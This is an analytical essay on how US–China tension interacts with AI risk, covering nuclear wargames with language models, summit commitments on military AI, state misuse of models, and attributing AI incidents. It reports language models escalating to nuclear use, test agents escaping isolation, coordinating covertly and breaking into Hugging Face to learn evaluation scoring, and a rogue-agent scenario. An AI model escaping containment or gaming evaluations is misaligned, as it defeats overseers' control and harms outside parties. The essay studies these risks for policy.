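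Researchers could test whether tension over Taiwan and the AI race affect each other by looking for events that directly affect only one of them. Taiwan's presidential election, due in January 2028, may raise or lower tension for reasons unrelated to AI. If American and Chinese developers then changed how long they tested their models, or their governments moved compute to military work, that would suggest that the tension affects the race. A sudden AI breakthrough would allow the reverse test. If Chinese patrols, landing exercises and fuel stockpiles increased in the following months, without a new arms sale or a dispute with Taipei to explain it, fear of AI would be a more likely cause. Patrols vary with the weather and the diplomatic calendar, so researchers would have to compare them with the same months in earlier years. Records of what leaders discussed would be better evidence, but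 they may stay secret for decades.

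## Does tension make military use of AI more likely to escalate a crisis?

Armed forces preparing for a war over Taiwan have a reason to let AI decide faster than people can. A commander who thinks enemy missiles could arrive within minutes can't wait half an hour for staff to agree. Software can sort the warnings and recommend a response, and the commander can save more time by letting it respond without human approval. The enemy then fears being slower and does the same, until neither side has much time to notice that a warning was wrong.

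Suppose, with invented figures, that each check of a warning takes five minutes and catches half of the remaining false alarms. A commander with 20 minutes can make four checks, which let through one false alarm in 16. A commander with ten minutes can make only two, which let through one in four. If each country has one false alarm during a crisis, cutting the time from 20 minutes to ten raises the chance that at least one country acts on its false alarm from 12% to 44%.

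AI could also help prevent escalation. If software halves the time it takes to check a warning, a commander with ten minutes can make four checks instead of two. But a frightened commander may use the saved time to shoot sooner. The checks also have to be independent, since four programs that read the same faulty sensor will probably all make the same mistake. Friendlier relations would reduce the commander's fear, whatever the software can do. Countries that don't expect to attack each other also lose little by letting people decide whether to shoot.

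A government might want its enemy to know that it has handed some control to automated systems. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automated systems back them. Automation makes the threat more credible by giving people less chance to back out, which would also make it harder for them to stop a response to a false alarm.

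### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne points out that earlier analysts mostly had to theorise about how AI systems would reason in a crisis. Researchers have since tested language models in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. An AI adviser with that last fault would give much the same advice even if relations with the rival improved.

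Payne's own games were longer, so that players could build reputations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

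In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, a much larger attack that could reach the enemy's homeland. The table covers the 14 times each model played a leader, so 7% is a single case.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
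|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario had a deadline. Its median highest action rose from 175 on Payne's scale, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, close to all-out war at 1,000. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

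The deadline made a gamble attractive because a player who was behind on the last turn would lose for good. It did not give the model less time to think about each move, so this result doesn't show that rushed decisions cause escalation. Leaders who feared losing their last chance to take Taiwan would be in a similar position to the model, but an officer with ten minutes to check an alarm has a different problem, which is too little time to think. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the story.

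The accidents in the games more closely resemble the danger of a false alarm. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the player who took the action knew that the escalation was unintended. At 10% per action, ten such actions would give a 65% chance of at least one accident. Payne recorded accidents in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents, one of them after it had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets. Players sometimes treated their own accident as an advantage, because the enemy might now think they were willing to take wild risks.

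### What the games leave out

Payne's games don't test whether tension causes escalation, because the two countries are enemies in every game. One leader's briefing describes the opponent as an imperialist power, and the other's describes an erratic opponent with a dangerously high tolerance for risk.

The scoring also rewards aggression. The side that escalates further on a turn generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory wins the game, so a leader who gives ground to calm the crisis moves closer to losing. Payne answers a related worry, that the Cold War setting steered the models, by noting how differently the three behaved in it. The setting therefore did not determine everything, but the rules could still have made all three more violent.

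Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. All three models he tested are American, so we can't tell from his results how a Chinese model would advise Beijing.

Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so the difference could be chance. But believing an opponent plausibly helps when it has promised restraint and makes things worse when it has promised to attack.

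Payne has published his code, so a better test would be easy to run. Researchers could rerun the same scenarios with briefings in which the two countries have kept their agreements for ten years, add a private line between the leaders, and stop rewarding escalation with territory. If the models still used nuclear weapons in almost every game, that would suggest better relations do little to restrain them.

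### From playing the leader to advising one

Payne says nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. Defence ministries are exploring them for intelligence analysis and planning, where a person can ignore their recommendations, so the 95% figure does not estimate how often a government with AI advisers would use nuclear weapons. Human leaders also have something at stake. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that models may lack any equivalent.

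Some of the findings could still apply to advice. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and might have discovered only during a real crisis that it was less cautious under a deadline. If a model never suggests a concession, the leader has to think of one without its help.

How much influence an advisory AI system has over a decision depends on how much time officials have. Payne notes that the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers during the missile crisis lasted 43 hours, which is long enough to reject a bad recommendation and work out a better one. Officials with only ten minutes are more likely to take the first option on the screen, so a system that formally only advises could come close to deciding. Tension would then make the same software more dangerous by cutting the time people have to disagree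 with it. Exercises with human players are a better way to find out how often people would disagree.

### The promises made in Lima and Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders have made two political commitments relevant to this question. In the first, the Lima statement, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman describe it more broadly, as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The difference matters because an AI system that warns a president of incoming missiles could cause a launch without making the decision itself.

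Two years later, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen that seems to cover far more than nuclear weapons. The public knows of it mainly from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role for humans | Control | Involvement |
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | Any military decision by AI, or only major operations |
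| Who announced it | The two governments | Bessent, on television |
| China's part in the public record | Xi affirmed it with Biden | Xi called for human control of AI, without mentioning military use |

Bessent's own statements leave unclear which decisions it covers. He first said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", again using SI, or "super intelligence", to mean AI in general. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, which Reuters reported and AsiaOne carried, he spoke only about launching major operations. The first version would cover a drone choosing where to patrol, while the last might not cover even that drone firing on a ship.

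In Xinhua's account of the meeting, published the day before Bessent spoke, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This could include AI used by the armed forces, but the account does not mention them. The account says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but it presents the statement on AI only as Xi's proposal.

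The omission doesn't mean Bessent was wrong, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. Besides the presidents' talks, a three-way summit with Russia in Shenzhen that week also led to commitments. It produced a leaders' declaration on a wide range of global governance questions, according to a reporter's question in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026).

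Neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The word "involved" is hard to interpret. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour is involved, but has an average of 36 seconds for each, which is too little time to check them properly. A rule meant to prevent mistakes would have to guarantee people enough time to check, or at least the information and authority to say no.

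The word "major" excludes much of what could start a crisis. If an autonomous Chinese boat rammed a Philippine patrol vessel, or American software disabled a Chinese radar for an hour, perhaps neither Beijing nor Washington would call it a major operation. Either incident could still lead to a confrontation that made major operations likely. Cyberattacks are especially hard to classify in advance, since a small intrusion can spread and black out a city.

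### What a promise nobody can check is worth

Neither country can verify that the other is keeping such promises. An inspector might see that a missile battery has a button for a human operator, but the owner could later change the software so that the battery fires without anyone pressing it. This is a serious objection, because governments automate partly for fear that the enemy already has, and a country that kept its word while the other cheated would be slower to respond.

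An unverifiable promise might still help in some cases, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose automating gives a country an expected loss of 2, because it may start a war by mistake. Keeping people in charge leads to no loss if the enemy does the same, and a loss of 10 if the enemy has automated. If *q* is the chance that the enemy has automated, keeping people in charge has an expected loss of 10*q*, so it is the better choice when *q* is below 20%. A promise that lowered *q* from 25% to 15% would change the decision, but one that lowered it from 60% to 50% would not. Such promises therefore help least when relations are worst.

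Nuclear weapons may be an easier case. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can afford to wait, so being slower does it less harm. If that harm is 3 instead of 10, keeping people in charge is better until *q* reaches 67%. This may help explain why Biden and Xi could agree to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions while their governments distrusted each other. The same promise would be harder to keep for missile defence and cyber operations, which leave less time to decide.

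Supporters of political commitments reply that these can work without inspectors, by shaping doctrine and giving officials a standard to cite. A staff officer who thinks a proposed system leaves people too little time to decide can object that it breaks the president's promise. Engineers can design the system to wait for approval, and commanders can train their crews to expect it. After a few years, removing the human would mean changing both the system's design and the crews' training.

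This is plausible, but the Lima statement is weak evidence for it, because both countries already had reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The statement may be more useful as a starting point for diplomacy. The dialogue on military AI that Camp and Bachman recommended would build on it and be a good place to define "major" and "involved".

The Shenzhen understanding gives officials less to cite, at least in Washington. An American officer objecting to a new weapon could quote only a television interview with Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who has no authority over the armed forces. A Chinese officer could quote Xi's own published words, although they are vaguer. An instruction from either defence ministry setting a minimum time for human review would be much better evidence that the promise had affected doctrine.

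A promise never to let AI start a major operation could also mislead both sides if they believe it. If Chinese commanders trust the American promise, they will assume that a person ordered any large attack by an American system, even if the system malfunctioned. The more the two governments trust each other's promise, the more they will need a way, such as the incident channel, to explain an attack that no one ordered.

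## Can better relations restrain states' misuse of AI?

An incident channel may help a government explain an attack that no one ordered, but it can't stop a government from ordering one. A government may use AI against its rival, through espionage, sabotage or propaganda, or against its own people, usually to watch them. Criminals and terrorists may also use AI in ways that threaten both countries.

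US–China relations should matter most for what the two governments do to each other, because a government that values the relationship has something to lose if its hackers are caught. They should also matter for crime and terrorism, since the two governments can share warnings. They should matter least for domestic surveillance, which depends mainly on a country's own courts, police and politics.

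### State-linked campaigns that used AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's findings, which it exaggerated and sometimes invented.

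Other governments have also adopted AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking operator whose targets and methods matched those of Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rebuild any malware that security products detected. Another user, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The Emirates are a close American partner, so good relations with Washington evidently don't stop a government from misusing an American model.

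Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and it competes with Chinese companies. Its cases are good evidence that states use AI in this way, but we can't use them to judge which states do it most.

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said were agents of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and accused them of attacking computer systems used for the Asian Winter Games. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's official time. No independent investigator has publicly confirmed either accusation, but few people doubt that the United States spies on China. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump seemed to equate the two countries' conduct in cyberspace, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About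 U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

The summit didn't end these disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew the publicly available one. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described the pressure on Anthropic as a response to a hacking incident linked to China. Before the September summit, officials reportedly planned to complain about AI-directed cyberattacks, according to *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026).

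Good relations could also make spying safer, because the victim may overlook some of it to protect the relationship. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret is worth 10 to a government and its spies have a 30% chance of being caught. When relations are bad, the government would lose 20 from the rival's response if they were caught. Its expected loss is 6, so it spies. When relations are good, it could also lose a trade deal, bringing the total to 40 and the expected loss to 12, so it holds back. But if the victim ignores half of the spying it discovers, the expected loss falls to 6 again and the government spies. The reported reluctance to act against Megaspeed for fear of upsetting China suggests that this could happen.

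### What happened after the 2015 agreement on cyber theft

The best historical test is the agreement Barack Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for its companies' competitive advantage. They also promised timely responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and set up a high-level dialogue to review those responses twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Each government was also to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime and stop attacks coming from its territory, as Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* sets out.

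The agreement left both governments free to spy for political and military purposes. It also required little of the United States, since Obama said, in remarks archived by the American Presidency Project, that his government did not spy for commercial gain.

The best-known measurements come from the security company FireEye, which studied 72 groups it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that American intelligence officials quietly agreed that activity had fallen. In June 2016, security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

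But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) considers several other causes, and their timing helps to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | When it happened | Could it have started the fall in mid-2014? |
|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of Chinese hacking | 2013 | Yes, after a delay |
| American indictment of five Chinese military officers | May 2014 | Yes |
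| Threat of American sanctions | April to September 2015 | No, but it could have prolonged the fall |
| Obama–Xi agreement | September 2015 | No, but it could have prolonged the fall |
| Reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces | Planned from 2013, mostly carried out from the end of 2015 | Perhaps in part |

The indictment best fits the timing of the decline in hacking. John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, emphasised it when he discussed the decline, though he had an obvious interest in its success. The reorganisation could also have reduced hacking, because Xi was bringing cyber operations under central control, which would leave officers less room to steal secrets for local companies on the side. He might have wanted this whatever the United States did.

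How much credit the agreement deserves depends on how far intrusions had already fallen when it was announced. If the monthly count had dropped from 70 to, say, 20 by then, the agreement could explain at most 15 of the total drop of 65 by May 2016.

FireEye's figures may also exaggerate the change. They include only the intrusions it detected, so hackers who became more careful would seem to have stopped. Of the 72 groups, 13 broke into company networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between the agreement and June 2016, according to CIO's *FireEye*. These intrusions don't prove that China broke the agreement, because a group may have acted without government support or stolen information for military use.

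The improvement didn't last. The two governments held the dialogue three times by the end of 2016 and once in a new form in October 2017, after which it lapsed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well outside the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against companies and said it violated the 2015 promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so worse relations may have brought the hacking back. But the theft may have resumed earlier, once the new Chinese cyber forces had settled in and the threat of sanctions had faded.

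The agreement is weak evidence that détente, a lasting relaxation of tension, restrains states. Relations were poor in the summer of 2015, and Xi made his promise while American officials were openly considering sanctions. Pressure probably persuaded China to negotiate, and the summit allowed Xi to make concessions without appearing to surrender. The promise may still have been useful, because it gave American officials an agreed rule to cite when they complained.

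A similar promise about AI would be harder to write. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). Chinese companies could say they had only asked a commercial service questions, and Beijing could say it had not knowingly supported them. A promise would also be harder to monitor. FireEye could follow particular groups partly because few had the skill to do what they did, but Anthropic finds that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation.

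### Surveillance at home

The Chinese surveillance cases in Anthropic's 2026 report mostly concern people the authorities had long watched, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners and Hong Kong democrats. One municipal cyber police unit used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau wrote its staff a manual on using AI for such work. Claude at first refused a user whom Anthropic linked to a police academy, but the user then obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic found its surveillance cases between January and July 2026, a period that included the Beijing summit, so warmer relations with Washington had evidently not ended the practice.

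In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. At the operator's request, he removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Nothing in US–China relations would have changed the intelligence service's reasons for wanting this. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on local models, so it still works without Claude.

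Relations could matter more when surveillance crosses borders. The Chinese state security bureau asked for details about the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A foreign government can complain about such a request, though it might keep quiet to protect a summit.

### Criminals and terrorists

Both governments have good reason to fear private misuse. Anthropic found that the method it had documented in the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign had spread within a year to every class of attacker it investigated. Criminals who had used Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic also found a user asking for help to make a virus more harmful.

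Xiao and colleagues warn that AI could give small groups biological capabilities that once only advanced state laboratories had. MacCarthy and Schonander report that, after the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. An expert quoted by China Daily (2026) wanted the two countries to share information about malicious uses, including threats to hospitals and power grids, and called such cooperation "responsible self-protection".

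Shared safeguards could prevent misuse that neither country can prevent alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards on an American model stop 95% of attempts to get dangerous help and those on a Chinese model stop 60%. If the two fail independently, someone who tries both models has a 43% chance of success. Raising the American figure to 99% lowers that chance only to 41%, but raising the Chinese figure to 95% lowers it to about 10%. The United States would therefore gain more from helping Chinese developers improve their safeguards than from perfecting its own.

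Open models are the main difficulty. Almost all of China's leading models are open, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. MacCarthy and Schonander call this an unsolved technical problem and want the two countries to work on it together. They oppose pressing China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. Their approach is probably right for keeping the talks going, but it leaves out restrictions on open models, which would most directly keep a dangerous model from terrorists.

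The United States and China should find it easier to cooperate on biology than on hacking. A pandemic would probably reach both countries, and neither could expect to control it. But a government that warns its rival about a software flaw can no longer use that flaw to spy on it. Governments also hire private hackers, so an investigation of a criminal group might expose the other government's contractors. Even in biology, shared test results would have to leave out details that could help someone make a weapon.

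The two governments would also have to agree on who counts as a terrorist. One Chinese operation in Anthropic's report tried to recruit informants with access to the new Syrian army's Uyghur units, which Beijing designates as terrorist. It looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom China could use as leverage. If American agencies shared intelligence on everyone China calls a terrorist, they could help it persecute exiles. Limiting cooperation to preventing particular acts, such as making a pathogen or attacking a hospital, would reduce this danger.

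### What the 2026 summits said about misuse

At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese account that Stan quoted. That account also reports that Trump supported dialogue and stronger cooperation on AI, but does not attribute the words about misuse to him. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two governments' later statements, and neither passage mentions preventing misuse. Xi's remark was therefore an offer, and neither side has explained which acts it would cover.

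Two months later in Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation against online fraud and drugs had produced good results and could go further, according to Xinhua. Police in both countries already handle such cases, so fraud that uses AI might be a practical place to start. The two governments would learn whether requests for evidence get prompt answers before they try to cooperate on anything as sensitive as biological weapons.

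### How to tell whether détente reduces misuse

A fall in successful attacks during a period of good relations would not by itself show that détente works. Companies might have improved their defences, or hackers might have moved to a model whose developer doesn't publish its findings. Researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes. If better defences are the cause, attempts should stay about level while fewer succeed. If governments have told their hackers to hold back, attempts should fall too, even against poorly protected targets.

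Anyone measuring the effect of better relations should also compare trends across target countries. Suppose Chinese state-linked groups make 40% fewer attempts on American targets in a year when US–China relations are good, and 25% fewer on Japanese ones. Relations with Washington might then explain about 15 percentage points of the American decline. The rest would more likely come from something that affected both countries, such as another reorganisation in China.

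The effect of détente is hardest to separate from that of deterrence, because governments often make threats and promises together, as they did in 2015. The most informative case would be if the United States withdrew a threat of sanctions while relations were good, and attempts on American companies stayed low. Conversely, if the trade truce collapsed in January 2027 and attempts rose within months, with no change in sanctions or defences, then good relations had probably been keeping them low.

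## Telling an AI accident from an attack, and the channels for asking

Counting a rival's cyberattacks requires investigators to work out who carried out each one, which is already hard when the hackers are people. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder because an agent may break into a foreign computer without being told to. A government that blames such an incident on the wrong cause or actor may retaliate against a country that did nothing, or ask for help from the country that is attacking it.

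### Why AI incidents are hard to attribute

After an ordinary cyberattack, investigators trace the computers it came from, compare its code with code from earlier attacks, and ask who stood to gain. If the clues all point to the same culprit, investigators can often name a group and sometimes a government. When an AI agent is involved, each clue may point to a different party.

AI agents may run on computers whose owner has nothing to do with them. Suppose agents attack an American bank from a data centre in Malaysia. The owner rented the machines to a company in Singapore, which rented them to one in China, which sells computing time to anybody with a credit card. American investigators would need help from companies in three countries, and each company has reasons to protect its customers.

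Identifying the model may not help much either. The Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations in 2025 used Claude, an American model. Most of China's leading models are open, so an attack by one of them could come from anywhere. A thief could also copy a closed model and run it without its developer's knowledge.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish. People who plan an attack usually leave orders, payments or messages behind. An AI agent with a harmless task may break into a computer because that helps it finish, and then there are no orders to find. The best evidence that the break-in was an accident is in the operator's own records, which the victim can't see and the operator could have edited.

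Two incidents from 2026 show how easily an accident could look like something worse. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported Bessent's statement that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. To a Chinese security official, that would look very much like espionage. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). Australia is an American ally. Chinese officials would have been much less inclined to believe OpenAI if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers.

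A government can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack as an accident. Each genuine accident, whoever causes it, makes "our agent got out" a more believable excuse for states that want to hide their attacks.

Chinese researchers share the concern about escalation. Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao Qian is deputy director, has published a warning that distrustful great powers could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

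### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how Americans handled this uncertainty in a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time.

Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players had to diagnose the crisis, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommend a response. They could speak for the department they represented but didn't have to imitate any real official.

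| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible.

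All four groups discussed who the attacker might be. Their preferred response depended heavily on their answer, above all on whether they saw China as the enemy or a partner.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since China would be the enemy |
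| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join the coalition |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

The players thought they could not combine these responses. If the United States rushed forces towards Taiwan, Chinese officials would be very unlikely to let American engineers help secure their networks. And if China turned out to be the attacker, the United States would have helped its enemy by sharing details of its weakest systems.

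The groups found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures would also give them time to investigate. But although not knowing who had attacked was a reason to wait, the players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action.

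An example with invented figures shows what a reliable answer might be worth. Suppose the committee has only two options, with these losses:

| | China attacked | An AI agent escaped |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobilise against China** | 20 | 80 |
| **Ask China for help** | 60 | 10 |

If both causes are equally likely, the expected loss is 50 from mobilising and 35 from asking for help. Now suppose a six-hour delay adds a loss of 5 but reveals the true cause. The committee will then choose correctly, for an average loss of 15, or 20 including the delay. Waiting is the best choice when the chance that China attacked is between about 13% and 93%. If the risk of another attack raises the loss from the delay to 20, that range shrinks to between 50% and 71%. A channel that produced an answer in one hour instead of six would therefore be most valuable when officials expected more attacks.

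The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

All four groups wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. They also asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. Some of these measures could cause a second misunderstanding. If the agents were running on machines in China, an American strike on them would be an attack on Chinese territory, and Chinese officers might not know or believe that the agents were the target.

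Players in every run said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI should exist before a crisis. In one run they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An emergency line over the ordinary internet might then fail, or carry messages an agent had altered.

The exercise is better evidence of how a diagnosis shapes a response than of how often officials would misdiagnose an incident. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control, and players who had come to discuss advanced AI probably thought of a rogue agent sooner than a real committee would. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise couldn't test whether anyone in Beijing would use the back channel the players wanted.

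### The break-in at Hugging Face

Something like a mild version of the first turn happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but many got out and broke into Hugging Face.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

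The conditions for finding the cause were unusually good. Both companies were based in the United States and could deal with each other directly, and an outside investigator was able to study how the agents had behaved and reasoned. No government had to decide within hours whether a foreign power was attacking it.

### A hypothetical: the same break-in at a Chinese company

Suppose instead that the agents had broken into a Chinese model-sharing platform and that, as in July, no incident channel existed. Everything in this example except the agents' behaviour is invented. The table compares what the two governments might have known in the first few hours.

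| Question | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything wrong? | Yes, since the platform's engineers can see the intrusion | Perhaps not, unless OpenAI has noticed and reported it |
| Where is it coming from? | Probably American machines, or rented ones elsewhere | OpenAI could find out from its own records |
| Did anyone order it? | No direct evidence | Agencies can check whether they did, and OpenAI can ask its staff |
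| How far could it spread? | Only what Chinese defenders can see | OpenAI could estimate how many agents were still running |

Beijing would know most about the damage and Washington could find out most about the cause, but the two governments would have no agreed way to combine that information.

Chinese investigators would see hundreds of intruders dividing up work and sharing what they learned. In an attack by people, that much coordination would be strong evidence of a large organisation, such as an intelligence agency. China had already accused the US National Security Agency of attacking its computers in 2025, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect the agency again.

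The true explanation would also sound implausible. An American diplomat would have to tell Chinese officials that the AI agents had attacked a Chinese company to find out how their own test was marked, and a cautious official might well take this for a cover story.

Even a simple denial would be awkward, because if the White House says it did not order this intrusion, China will expect the same assurance next time and take silence as a confession. Governments that spy therefore tend not to comment on any operation, which makes it harder for them to clear themselves when they are innocent.

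Beijing might meanwhile cut connections to American cloud services or break into the machines that the agents were using. If American officials still hadn't heard about the agents, they would take this for an unprovoked Chinese cyberattack. Each government would then have misattributed an incident and would have real evidence that the other was attacking it.

### What earlier crisis lines achieved

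A crisis channel is an agreed line that lets two governments reach each other quickly in an emergency. The best-known one connected Moscow and Washington from August 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages.

The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular films. Putting messages in writing avoided hasty remarks, and each side used its own language, leaving the translation to the receiver. Operators exchanged test messages every hour so they would quickly notice if the link failed.

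The line proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli aircraft and boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and officials in Washington did not know at first who had done it. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. This gave Soviet leaders a harmless explanation of something they could see, before they thought of a worse one. Johnson didn't need to persuade them to trust him in general.

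But governments with a hotline still need to agree on when to use it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and risk nuclear war. The word "unexplained" meant that a government had to give warning before it had finished investigating. From 1988 the two governments also had permanently staffed centres to exchange notifications. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that they could use these centres to ask about worrying cyber incidents, which is close to what an AI channel would need.

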